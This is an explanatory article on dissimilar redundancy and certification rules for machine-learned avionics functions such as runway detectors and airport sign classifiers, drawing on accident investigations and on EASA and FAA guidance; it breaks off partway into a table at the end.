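# Dissimilar redundancy for machine-learned avionics functions

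## Why aircraft use a second channel, and what a learned function changes

Dissimilar redundancy means giving one function of a machine two or more processing paths that work in different ways, so that a single fault is less likely to defeat all of them. Aircraft makers have relied on it for decades in flight controls, and nuclear engineers in reactor shutdown systems. Its newer use in avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft, is for learned functions, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A learned function may find a runway in a camera image, read taxiway signs or detect other aircraft in the sky. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights that a training procedure sets using labelled examples.

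A second channel helps only against causes of failure that do not affect both channels. Fog obscures the view of two cameras behind the same windscreen, and two networks trained on the same mislabelled images may make the same mistake. Much of the engineering work is finding such shared causes before they lead to failures in flight.

### One camera, one network, one output

The simplest design uses one camera and one neural network. Suppose its task is to find the runway during an approach to land. For each camera image, the network calculates the coordinates of the runway's four corners, and ordinary software converts these into the aircraft's position relative to the touchdown point.

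A network can also output four corners from a bad image. A straight road between fields or a runway half lost in glare may produce them. Many networks output a confidence score with the answer, but the score comes from the same image and largely the same weights, so whatever corrupts the answer can also corrupt the score. Nothing in the design lets the pilot or the autopilot tell whether an output with a high score is right.

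Avionics engineers would call this a lack of integrity, the trust that a system will not give misleading output without a timely warning. They distinguish integrity from availability, the share of time the system gives usable output. The one-camera design can have excellent availability, because it nearly always produces an output, but very poor integrity.

### Adding a comparator and a fallback

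A channel is one complete path from sensor through processing to output. The camera and its network make up one channel. A designer can add a second, such as a satellite navigation receiver with a small program that subtracts the aircraft's position from the surveyed position of the runway. Each channel has its own sensor and processing module, and both estimate the same quantity.

Both estimates go to a comparator, which compares the channels' outputs and passes, blocks or replaces them. The simplest comparator checks the difference between the two positions against a threshold. It sends the camera's position to the display or the autopilot if the difference is below the threshold, and blocks the position and starts the fallback if the difference is above it. The fallback is whatever the aircraft or crew does next. For example, the guidance symbol may disappear from the display, and the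 pilot may break off the approach or continue on other instruments. A comparator is of little use without a workable fallback, because the aircraft must still land after the position is blocked.

Setting the threshold is a compromise, because making it tight enough to catch moderate errors also blocks good outputs. Even healthy sensors of the same type never give exactly the same value, as Peter Lemme, a former Boeing avionics supervisor, points out in Satcom.guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019).

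Redundancy means having more than one channel for the same function. According to Lemme, its two purposes are to recognise a failure and to continue operating despite one. Two sources are enough to recognise a failure, but continuing to operate usually requires a third to break the tie.

Identical channels serve both purposes well as long as failures occur at random. If two units each fail on average once in 10,000 flight hours, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. This multiplication is not valid for common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several channels. *Optimizing avionics reliability with dissimilar redundant architectures* (Hearn, 2018) lists lightning, electromagnetic interference, fire and software bugs among such causes. Hearn works for Curtiss-Wright, which sells computer boards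 for these architectures, but the list is uncontroversial.

Engineers usually guard against common-cause failures by using dissimilar channels, which can differ in design, data, sensors or physical principle. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, which engineers use more heavily as the uncertainty or the consequences grow. His example of the strongest form is a nuclear plant, where shutdown rods, borated water and a concrete containment have almost nothing in common. Two programs written by separate teams have much more in common, so they offer weaker protection.

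### The Perpignan accident

An Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that swing to line up with the airflow. The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, and above a certain value the wing stalls. The flight-control computers use the readings to keep the pilot from pulling the aircraft into a stall.

On 27 November 2008, an XL Airways Germany A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people aboard. It was on a check flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported its findings in *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010), and Albright (2016) reproduces the chronology at length.

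The failure began three days before the flight, when workers rinsed dust off the newly painted fuselage without covering the vanes, and water got into sensors 1 and 2. The water froze between 15:04 and 15:06 universal time, while the aircraft was level at about 32,000 feet. The two vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which are ordinary values for cruise, for the rest of the flight. The aircraft's monitoring gave the crew no warning because the two readings agreed with each other and matched the flight conditions at the time.

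About forty minutes later the crew improvised a check of the stall protections at low altitude. At 15:44:30 the captain levelled off at 3,000 feet and let the speed fall, waiting for the protections to activate. They did not activate when the speed fell below 107 knots, the minimum they should have held, and at 15:45:05 the stall warning sounded at 99 knots. The captain applied full thrust. By then the automatic trim had driven the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. The flight-control system soon reverted to a mode without automatic trim, and the captain could not hold the nose down. The recording stops 62 seconds after the first warning.

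Ice was one of several causes. Airbus's own manual places this check at 14,000 feet, the pilots had no training as a test crew, and nobody touched the manual trim wheel. But the crew was testing a protection that two frozen vanes had already disabled. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011), both BEA investigators, infer that the third vane still worked because the stall warning came close to the correct angle.

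Lemme describes what happened as two failed sensors outvoting a good one. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, explains the mechanism in more detail in its *Interim Report* (2015) on a similar event. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321, a longer member of the same family, was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people aboard when two of its three vanes froze. The flight-control computer on that type averages the three angles and rejects any source that differs from the average by more than a threshold. As long as sources 1 and 2 pass this test, the computer uses only those two in its further calculations.

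If two vanes freeze at angle *a* and the third correctly measures *b*, the average is (2*a* + *b*)/3, which is twice as far from the correct reading as from the frozen ones. For example, if the vanes freeze at 4 degrees and the true angle is 10, the average is 6, so the frozen readings differ from it by 2 degrees and the correct reading by 4. The correct reading therefore crosses any threshold first. This happened on the A321, where the computer rejected source 3.

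In 2008 the frozen angle was too low for the slow flight that followed, so the protection never acted. The angle that triggers the protection falls as Mach number rises, and on the A321 it dropped just below the frozen value. The protection pushed the nose down unnecessarily, and the aircraft reached a descent rate of about 4,000 feet per minute before the crew stopped it. They regained normal handling by switching off one of the two agreeing sources, on advice from technicians on the ground who had looked at all three values. A US Department of Transportation rule, published after reports of multiple blockages, requires new software or upgraded units for these computers across the A320 family.

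The French findings also mention a cockpit message that is relevant to dissimilarity. The A320 calculates its weight in two ways. One computer derives it from the angle of attack, and another subtracts the fuel burned from the take-off weight. With the vanes stuck, the two weights drifted apart and a "CHECK GW" (gross weight) message appeared. The crew did not notice it. The comparison between dissimilar sources therefore detected the fault that the comparison between similar vanes had missed, but it triggered no automatic response.

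### Different computers for the same controls

Airbus and Boeing had long applied dissimilarity to the computers themselves. According to Hearn, the A320 has five dissimilar flight-control computers running four different software packages, and the Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers with dissimilar processors, each sending its data through its own channel. On NASA's space shuttle, four computers ran identical software and a fifth ran an independent program as a backup. Each arrangement is meant to prevent a flaw in one processor design or one program from stopping every computer at once.

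The A320 that crashed at Perpignan carried dissimilar equipment, but it didn't help because dissimilarity protects only against faults that arise after the channels separate. The fault was upstream of that point. Different processors that receive the same two frozen angle-of-attack readings will produce the same wrong result, even though each calculates correctly.

### What is different about a learned function

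Hardware faults mostly come from wear, damage and chance. A connector may corrode in one unit but not in its neighbour, so a spare copy of the same unit is a good defence. A coding mistake, however, is present in every copy of the program and takes effect whenever the triggering input arrives, which is why the makers of flight controls turned to using different programs. Once engineers have found the mistake, though, they can identify the faulty line and the requirement it violates, and correct it.

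Like a coding mistake, an error in a learned function is the same in every copy. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned component, whereas instructions determine that of a classical one. Training involves chance, through the choice of examples and often the starting weights, but in the designs that certification work has mostly considered, the weights stay fixed afterwards. Two computers running the same network on the same image will therefore return the same answer, barring a hardware fault, and a comparator between them will find no disagreement even if that answer is wrong.

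A learned function often has no faulty line of code to find, either. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, defines supervised learning as using pairs of inputs and correct outputs to approximate a function too complex to implement easily. Engineers train a network to recognise runways because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as one. Regulators approve conventional avionics software through a documented chain from requirement to code to test, with more rigour at the stricter development assurance levels, which are graded from A to E. In a learned function, a table of numbers, the network's weights, takes the place of the code in that chain. An engineer can establish that the network misses wet runways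 in low sun, but not which weight causes the error.

Such errors cluster in regions of the input space, the set of all images the camera could deliver. If the training images included few wet runways in low sun, for example, the network may do badly throughout that region. An average error rate doesn't show this clustering. A rate of one error per thousand test images could come from isolated errors spread across many approaches, or from long unbroken runs of errors on a few approaches and almost none on the rest. Averaging over successive images helps very little during such a run, because the next image shows the same low sun and wet asphalt.

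Delseny and colleagues divide the error of a learned function into three parts, which are useful for judging what a second network can do:

- **Approximation error** is the distance between the ideal function and the closest one that the chosen type of model can represent. A second network of a different architecture may have a different approximation error.
- **Estimation error** arises because the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, so that the best function for the sample is not the best one overall. Separately collected data can change it.
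- **Optimisation error** is what remains when the training procedure stops short of the best function for its data, for instance in a local minimum. Another training run from other starting weights may end somewhere else.

Retraining the same architecture on the same data therefore addresses the third part and leaves the other two largely unchanged. Even two networks that differ in all three respects may still share a camera, a definition of the task and a set of labelling instructions. Similarly, Bishop's review of conventional software found that when separate teams wrote programs for the same job, their shared faults came mainly from the specification, usually because it was incomplete or ambiguous. A training set partly serves as a specification, so two networks trained on one dataset are in roughly the position of two teams working from the same unclear document. How often separately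 built channels err together has to be measured.

### Two decision rules

The designer has to decide how the comparator combines the two channels' outputs. For a yes-or-no function there are two basic rules, and each reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The figures in the table are illustrative and are based on two channels that err independently, each missing 1% of real events and giving a false alarm in 1% of the cases where there is no event.

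| | Act only if both agree | Act if either reports |
|---|---|---|
| A false output needs | both channels to be wrong together | one wrong channel |
| A missed event needs | one channel to miss it | both channels to miss it |
| False outputs | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Missed events | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Main gain | fewer wrong outputs | fewer misses |
| Main cost | lower availability | more false alarms |

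The rule "act only if both channels agree" suits an output that steers the aircraft, such as its position relative to the runway, provided the aircraft can do without that output for a while. For a continuous quantity like position, the channels agree when their values differ by less than a set threshold. A wrong value gets through when both channels are wrong by similar amounts in the same direction, or when the error is smaller than the threshold.

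"Act if either reports" suits warnings, where the dangerous failure is silence. The Boeing 737 uses it for stall warning. Each side of the aircraft has its own sensors and its own stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column. Either side can trigger the warning, so one dead sensor cannot silence both. But one bad sensor can set off a false warning alone, as Satcom.guru explains, and a false warning can itself be a hazard. False stall warnings occurred on Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the two 737 MAX flights that crashed in 2018 and 2019. The same bad readings also corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays, so the crews had a stall warning and doubtful instruments at the same time.

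The small figures in the table hold only if the channels' errors are independent. Suppose each channel errs with probability *m*, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors have no linear association and 1 when the channels always err on the same inputs. The probability that both channels err on the same input is then *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*). At *m* = 1% and *r* = 0, this gives the 0.01% in the table. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 0.11%, eleven times as much, and at *r* = 1 the joint failure rate is 1% and the second channel contributes nothing. When *m* is small, even a small correlation makes the second term larger than the first, so making each channel more accurate reduces joint failures by less than *m*² suggests unless the shared causes of error shrink too.

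A third channel would allow a majority vote in place of either rule, but Bishop's analysis suggests that this can be less safe than a fail-safe pair, which takes the safe action whenever its two programs disagree. Let *p* be the probability that any one program is free of faults. The pair is unsafe only if both programs are faulty, which has probability (1 − *p*)². The triple fails to mask a fault if two or more of its programs are faulty, which has probability (1 − *p*)² × (1 + 2*p*), up to three times as high. With *p* at 0.9, about 99% of pairs are safe, compared with 97% of triples. Bishop makes the pessimistic assumption that faulty programs all contain similar faults, and he doubts that anyone would accept such probabilities as a safety argument. The comparison still explains why shutdown systems often use pairs. An aircraft on approach has fewer safe options than a reactor, which can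 simply stop, and each unnecessary rejection exposes the aircraft to the risks of its fallback.

### Which channel is wrong

A comparator with two channels also cannot identify which one is wrong, whatever threshold it uses. If the camera channel places the runway 40 metres to the left of where the satellite channel places it, the network may have mistaken a taxiway for the runway, the satellite position may have drifted, or each channel may be off by 20 metres in opposite directions. The comparator receives the same 40-metre difference in each case. It can detect that something is wrong and shut the function off, which engineers call fail-passive behaviour. Boeing proposed this for MCAS, the automatic nose-down trim function of the 737 MAX, which would compare both angle-of-attack sensors to detect any single failure.

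To continue after its channels disagree, the system needs information that the comparison doesn't provide. A designer can decide in advance which channel the system will always follow, for instance satellite navigation over the network. The learned function then adds little when the satellite signal has failed, which may be when the crew would want it. A third channel can break the tie, but it carries the risk shown by the Perpignan accident.

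Alternatively, each channel can test its own health, an approach Lemme prefers for angle-of-attack sensors. He argues that these tests can detect a large constant offset during the take-off roll and a sudden jump almost immediately, without comparing the vane with another, and that both 737 MAX sensors would have failed them before they could trigger a stall warning. For learned functions, the nearest equivalent is a monitor that checks for out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data). Cima and colleagues consider this essential because a network's measured performance carries over to new images only if they come from the kind of conditions the developers planned for. An alarm from the monitor gives the system a reason to distrust the camera channel in particular.

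Self-tests also miss some faults. The Perpignan vanes froze at angles that were correct for cruise, so they showed no offset or jump and would have passed both of Lemme's tests at that moment. A network can likewise give a wrong output for an image that its monitor classifies as normal, and then the other channel is the only remaining check.

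## What certification rules let a designer claim for a second channel

A designer who adds a second channel usually wants credit for it, which means permission to use the learned function in a more critical role or to develop it with less evidence than that role would otherwise require. Regulators decide on this credit by starting with the harm a failure could do and working out from it what engineers must do on each component. This method is much older than learned functions, and the newer documents on machine learning build on it.

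### From the hazard to a target

Safety engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function can fail and how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. One function usually has several entries. For example, runway guidance may disappear from the display with a warning, which causes the pilot little difficulty on a clear day. It may also show a false position with no warning, which can kill everyone aboard if the aircraft is in cloud close to the ground. A comparator makes false positions rarer but disappearances more frequent, so engineers have to assess both.

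For large aeroplanes, EASA sorts the effects of failures into five classes in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on system safety, and limits the average probability of each per flight hour. The last column shows the development assurance level (DAL) for a function whose failure has an effect in that class.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
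| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew that may not cope, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 1 in 1,000, for reference only | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

The figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from accident statistics. When regulators set it, large aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them. A separate requirement forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. A function whose failure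 could be catastrophic therefore needs some second safeguard, even if its first channel is extremely reliable.

### A level is not a failure rate

Safety assessments usually treat only hardware as subject to random failure and put no number on the reliability of software, according to EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Concept Paper Issue 02, 2024). For software, they rely on disciplined development to reduce the risk of a harmful mistake to an acceptable level. Engineers can estimate how often a circuit board fails from records of past failures, but they have no such figure for a program, so Level A does not mean that a program fails once in a billion hours.

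The development assurance level (DAL) determines how rigorous the development process must be. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a level A program has to meet 71 objectives and a level D program 26. Level C tests must execute every statement in the program, while level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Nobody knows by what factor the extra work reduces failures. A designer therefore can't assume that two level C programs running in parallel each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ and multiply the two to get a joint failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰.

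Some of this work is meaningless for neural networks. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve full coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A designer who cannot produce the usual evidence for a network has a strong reason to look for a rule that lowers the network's assurance level.

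### How independence lowers a level

Such a rule exists in ARP4754A, which the standards body SAE International issued in 2010. The current revision is *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). Eric Peterson, an engineer at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and vice-chair of the responsible committee, told Aerospace America that revision B is a general update that clears up problems of interpretation. EASA names revision B as a basis for allocating levels to systems that contain learned functions.

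The allocation goes through these steps:

1. The engineers take one failure from the hazard assessment, such as a false runway position without warning, and give the function the level for its class.
2. They look for every combination of development errors that could produce the failure. The functions or components in one combination are its members.
3. If an error in one member is enough to cause the failure, that member takes the full level.
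4. If the failure requires errors in at least two members, and the engineers can show that these are independent, they may lower some of the levels as in the table below.
5. They repeat the exercise for every other failure to which a member contributes. Each member keeps the highest level that results.

| Failure class | One member keeps the full level | Two members share the burden |
|---|---|---|
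| Catastrophic | One at A, the others at C or higher | Two at B, any others at C or higher |
| Hazardous | One at B, the others at D or higher | Two at C, any others at D or higher |
| Major | One at C, the others as their own effects require | Two at D, any others as their own effects require |

The levels for "the others" are minimums. A member whose errors could cause a hazardous failure on their own needs level B, even if the table would otherwise permit a lower level. A designer cannot apply the reduction twice by dividing a function into more parts. If a function has a catastrophic failure, each combination must still contain one member at level A or two at level B, however many parts the function has.

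If a false runway position would be catastrophic and the designer pairs a camera and network with a satellite navigation channel, the satellite channel could have level A and the network level C, or both could have level B. The comparator would need level A if a mistake in it could put a false position on the display while both channels were right, because that mistake alone could cause the catastrophic failure. Level A is usually feasible for a comparator because it can be a short conventional program.

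### What the members must not share

A claim of independence under ARP4754A has two parts. Functional independence means that the redundant components do different things, so one mistake in the requirements is unlikely to affect both. For example, wheel brakes and thrust reversers both slow an aircraft after landing, but engineers write different requirements for them. Independence of development means that the components differ enough in technology, processor, programming language or development team that the same development mistake is unlikely in both.

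A design might have separately developed components or different functions, but not both. When separate teams write two programs from one specification, the programs can have a lower development assurance level, but the function they jointly perform keeps the full level because a mistake in its requirements would affect both programs. When two different functions run on the same component, the functions can have a lower level, but the component must keep the full level.

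Two networks trained on the same labelled images are like the two programs with one specification, so the images and labels would have to meet the full level of the function by the logic of ARP4754A. This extends the rule, though, because ARP4754A was not written with data-driven requirements in mind. Bezzecchi and colleagues list this among the recognised gaps in the existing standards.

Engineers test the claim of independence with a common-mode analysis, a method from the companion document, SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023). They start from a fault tree, a diagram of the events that lead to a failure, and find each point where two events must both happen. There they go through a checklist of causes that could produce both events: mistakes in requirements or design, manufacturing defects, errors in installation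 or maintenance, and conditions such as heat or lightning. If they can't show that the design excludes a cause or that the remaining risk is acceptable, they must change the design.

The rinse water that disabled two vanes before the Perpignan accident would be classed under maintenance. In the runway example, the analysis might find that both channels take the runway's position and dimensions from the same database entry. An error in that entry could shift both estimates by the same amount, and the comparator would detect no difference. The remedy could be a separate source for one channel or an independent check of the entry before the flight.

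The analysis produces an engineering argument that the regulator accepts or rejects. This argument does not include a measured correlation between the members' errors. Such a correlation usually cannot be measured for conventional software, because good programs fail too rarely for anyone to collect joint failures. A neural network that misreads one image in a thousand, however, produces enough errors to compare.

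### The documents on learned functions in late 2026

The new documents were all drafts, proposals or non-binding guidance in late 2026. EASA's are the most detailed. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them as a team (Level 2). These AI levels describe how much authority the system has, so a Level 1 system may still need a strict development assurance level (DAL).

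On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal's general framework covers technical robustness, explainability and "safety risk mitigation", EASA's term in Issue 02 for monitors and backup systems. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period for NPA 2025-07 had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

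EASA (2026) published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August; it was still a proposal in September. It extends the guidance to advanced automation (Level 3), in which the human may be remote or absent. This affects redundancy because many designs hand control to the pilot when their channels disagree. If no pilot is present, the fallback has to be automatic and needs its own assurance level. Even when a pilot is present, simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, according to a paper EASA (2026) wrote for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

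SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing learned functions. They held an open consultation in August and September 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG 114* page later listed the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the working group, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for A and B. It leaves system-level safety assessment largely unchanged, with some added interpretation for machine learning. A designer who follows it would therefore still use the allocation rule and common-mode analysis to justify a second channel.

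Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the seven principles in the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, none of which deals specifically with redundancy. The FAA intends to work within existing aviation processes, start with low-criticality uses, and approve only networks that stop learning before they enter service. It settles new questions project by project in issue papers, which record how an applicant will show compliance. So an American applicant would argue for a second channel under the ordinary rules and have to agree with the FAA on the evidence for the network.

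The FAA also thinks the draft of ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the trained model that flies. It has told industry that it expects evidence on six characteristics of the model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, its expected error, the confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and the completeness of its data. All six describe a single model, so a designer could document them thoroughly for each of two networks and still not know how often both are wrong at the same time.

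### EASA's limits on lowering the level

In Issue 02, EASA set two limits that it plans to revisit as experience grows. At first, it will not accept learned components that include items at level A or B. It also forbids lowering the level of items inside an "AI/ML constituent". In the draft standard, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the constituent consists of the models that perform a specific function and the processing of their inputs and outputs.

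The first limit removes one of the two options for catastrophic failures, because a network cannot be one of two members at level B. It can be used only at level C, alongside a conventional member at level A. For hazardous failures, a network at level C could be paired with another member at the same level or support a conventional one at level B.

How the second limit affects a pair of networks depends on where the designer draws the boundary of the constituent. EASA wants designers to allocate levels to constituents but not to the parts inside them, and it allows different levels for different constituents of one system. Suppose two networks both find the runway, and a wrong answer would be hazardous. If they count as separate constituents, the ordinary rule could give each of them level C. If they and their comparator count as one constituent, because together they perform one function,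 both networks would need level B, and EASA would not accept them. The first edition of ED-324 would not help at level B either. The designers of the runway sign classifier in the next section use the allocation rule for such a pair of networks.

Bezzecchi and colleagues read EASA's position more strictly, as refusing a learned component any credit merely for being part of a larger system. The other reading also rules out that credit. It is less clear whether demonstrating that two learned constituents are independent earns credit, and an applicant would want to settle this with EASA before choosing the architecture.

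### Putting a number on independence

When an applicant duplicates a learned function to make it more reliable, EASA also asks them to verify that the expected improvement occurs, for example by checking that items that must be independent have uncorrelated errors. This demands more than the usual common-mode analysis because it covers how the components behave as well as how they were built.

EASA also includes the network in the probability calculation, although engineers normally leave software out of it. Where a safety assessment requires figures, the applicant should convert the network's measured performance into a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure will occur. The estimate should include a margin for the difference between the network's error on development data and its error on new data. EASA acknowledges that the link between machine-learning probabilities and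 safety analysis needs further research.

A correlation below 1% between two networks' errors can raise their joint failure rate to the allowed limit. Suppose the two networks may be wrong together at most once in 100,000 hours, and treat each hour as one trial. If each network errs in one trial out of 1,000 and their errors are independent, they fail together once in a million trials, a tenth of the allowed rate. If their errors have a correlation *r*, the formula from the previous section gives a joint failure rate of about 10⁻⁶ + *r* × 10⁻³, which reaches the limit of 10⁻⁵ when *r* is about 0.009.

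Testing for such a small correlation takes a lot of data. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites the standard statistical result that *n* independent trials without a failure support an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. To show by testing alone that the joint failure rate is below 10⁻⁵, the designer needs about 300,000 trials with no joint failure. A single network would need the same number of failure-free trials to meet the same limit. Adding a second network therefore lets the designer reach the target with much less accurate networks, but it does not shorten the test campaign. Successive images from one approach show nearly the same scene, so they count as far fewer independent trials than the number of images.

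Part of the case for independence therefore has to come from the design. A satellite receiver does not depend on light, so the designer can rule out glare as a shared cause of failure without data from 300,000 approaches. There is no comparable physical argument for two networks that use the same camera, so the designer must rely much more on test data.

EASA notes that these error estimates are averages over all inputs. Its suggested procedure includes searching the network's operational design domain (the range of conditions its developers designed it for) for conditions in which errors are unusually frequent. The applicant can then add an architectural safeguard or prohibit use in those conditions. If a network does badly on wet runways in low sun, this procedure would favour a second channel that works without sunlight over one that performs slightly better on average.

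### Monitors and backups

Issue 02 treats monitors both as a normal part of the design and as compensation for missing evidence. In the first role, a monitor detects inputs outside the operational design domain, and the rest of the system must then take over and keep the aircraft safe. EASA observes that detecting such inputs is fairly simple when there are a few numerical inputs but much harder with camera images, for which it suggests a separate program that recognises unfamiliar images.

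EASA calls the compensating role safety risk mitigation. It applies when developers cannot fully explain a network or fully meet the objectives of "learning assurance", the planned work that shows a trained component meets its requirements and handles new data. The main example is a monitor that checks the network's output, switches the function to a harmless state when it detects a problem, and hands over to a traditional backup system. A simpler measure is to let the user switch the function off. EASA considers such measures more likely to be needed as the system's authority and criticality rise.

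EASA lets an applicant use a monitor to make up for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or information security. An applicant who has not worked out how the network can fail cannot solve the problem by adding a monitor, since nobody would know which failures the monitor has to catch. The monitor and backup also go through the safety assessment, and they may have to meet independence requirements. A monitor that judges the runway position from the same camera image as the network would have difficulty meeting them.

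### Architecture in place of evidence

Engineers disagree about how far this compensation should go. Tan summarises the case for architecture from a 2025 paper by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Where engineers can provide only weak assurance for a component, such as a learned one, the system's design should compensate. For instance, it could include a strongly assured guard that checks the component during operation, or a diverse secondary channel. A guard is attractive because it can be small and conventional, and the hard proof then applies to it instead of to a network nobody fully understands. The option of one member at A and another at C likewise pairs a strongly assured part with a less assured one.

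*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), shows how complete such protection can be in a favourable case. It uses simplified versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that looks up its advice in a large table of traffic situations. Even a heavily reduced table for the unmanned-aircraft version exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. The researchers trained networks to reproduce the simplified tables, ran them on every entry, and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the system checks this small store before using the network. The best designs reproduced at least 97% of the entries correctly, and the store corrected the rest.

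The guarantee is exact because the researchers already had the right answer for every entry in the table. It covers only those points, but real aircraft also fly between them. Nobody can list every possible camera image with its correct runway corners, so a runway detector's guard has to be another fallible estimate of the same position. The example therefore supports Bloomfield and Rushby's argument where a complete specification exists, but gives much less support to a second channel for vision.

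The opposing view is that the learned component must be assured on its own evidence. The FAA applied this view to the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, a small network that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. Collins chose an advisory function at level D, in which the pilot makes every decision. It documented the network's design, training data, intended conditions and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how the network could comply. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the network received no relief for being only a component of a larger piece of software. The project shows that a network can meet level D on its own evidence, but it has little bearing on whether one could meet level A or B.

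EASA's present limits allow a level C network in a function whose failure is classed as catastrophic when it is paired with a conventional level A channel, but not on its own. The designer must still produce all the evidence that level C requires for the network, and must show that the conventional channel does not share the network's failures.

This credit also depends on both channels working. If jamming blocks the satellite signal during an approach, the conventional channel is lost and the comparator can no longer check the network's output. The camera could still guide the aircraft, and the operator may have bought it for this situation. But the network would then be performing alone a function whose failure is classed as catastrophic, with evidence only for level C, which the allocation rule does not permit. The designer has to provide another independent channel or withdraw the guidance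 when the satellite signal fails.

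## Two neural networks that read airport signs

Under the allocation rule, two level D components can together perform a level C function if their development errors are independent. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center tried this with two neural networks that find and classify airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. They built both networks and a comparator, then checked the design against the objectives for level C software. The system is a case study that runs on ordinary computers and is not part of an aircraft project.

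Pilots taxiing at a large airport navigate by signs beside the pavement. Signs with a red background carry mandatory instructions, such as "no entry", and yellow ones give information such as directions. How strictly engineers must develop a sign reader depends on what the aircraft does with its output. If it only announces signs to a pilot who can also see them, a failure is minor and level D is enough. The 2023 design by Dmitriev and colleagues warns the crew of a dangerous sign and can brake the aircraft, so they assign it level C. They assign level B or A to a version that guides an aircraft without a pilot.

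### Why level C called for a second network

The group had begun with level D. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) goes through the software standard DO-178C objective by objective. The standard distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which give enough detail for a programmer to write the code. A trained network consists of simple arithmetic and a fixed list of weights, so a programmer can code it directly. The paper therefore treats the network as the low-level requirements and the written specification above it as the high-level requirements.

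Nobody can trace individual weights to requirements, but a level D network does not have to meet the objectives for low-level requirements, which apply only from level C upwards.

The group then built a level D sign reader with a single network, as Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. A script moved the viewpoint in the FlightGear flight simulator past airport signs and saved labelled images, of which the group kept 500. The group tested the network on some of these images and on about 50 frames from YouTube taxiing videos, then trained it further on the real frames. Its "average precision" exceeded 99%. The group uses this term for the share of signs that the network detected correctly, which most researchers would call recall.

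The traceability objectives apply again at level C. In *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) proposed addressing them by combining an architectural safeguard with additional verification methods. The 2023 case study applied this approach.

### The two channels

Both networks receive the same image and output a class and a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses the sign, for each sign they find. One is the YOLOv2 network from the level D study. It locates and classifies objects in a single pass and extracts visual features with a 19-layer network called DarkNet-19. Its developers worked in MATLAB and used FlightGear images.

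The other network is a Faster R-CNN, which works in two stages, first proposing regions that may contain an object, then classifying them and refining the boxes. It extracts features with the 50-layer ResNet-50. A different person built it in Python and trained it on images from another simulator, X-Plane. It reached an average precision of 100% on its test images.

Eight architecture requirements specify how the channels should differ and how the system should compare them. Dmitriev and colleagues report carrying out six.

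| Requirement | What the developers did |
|---|---|
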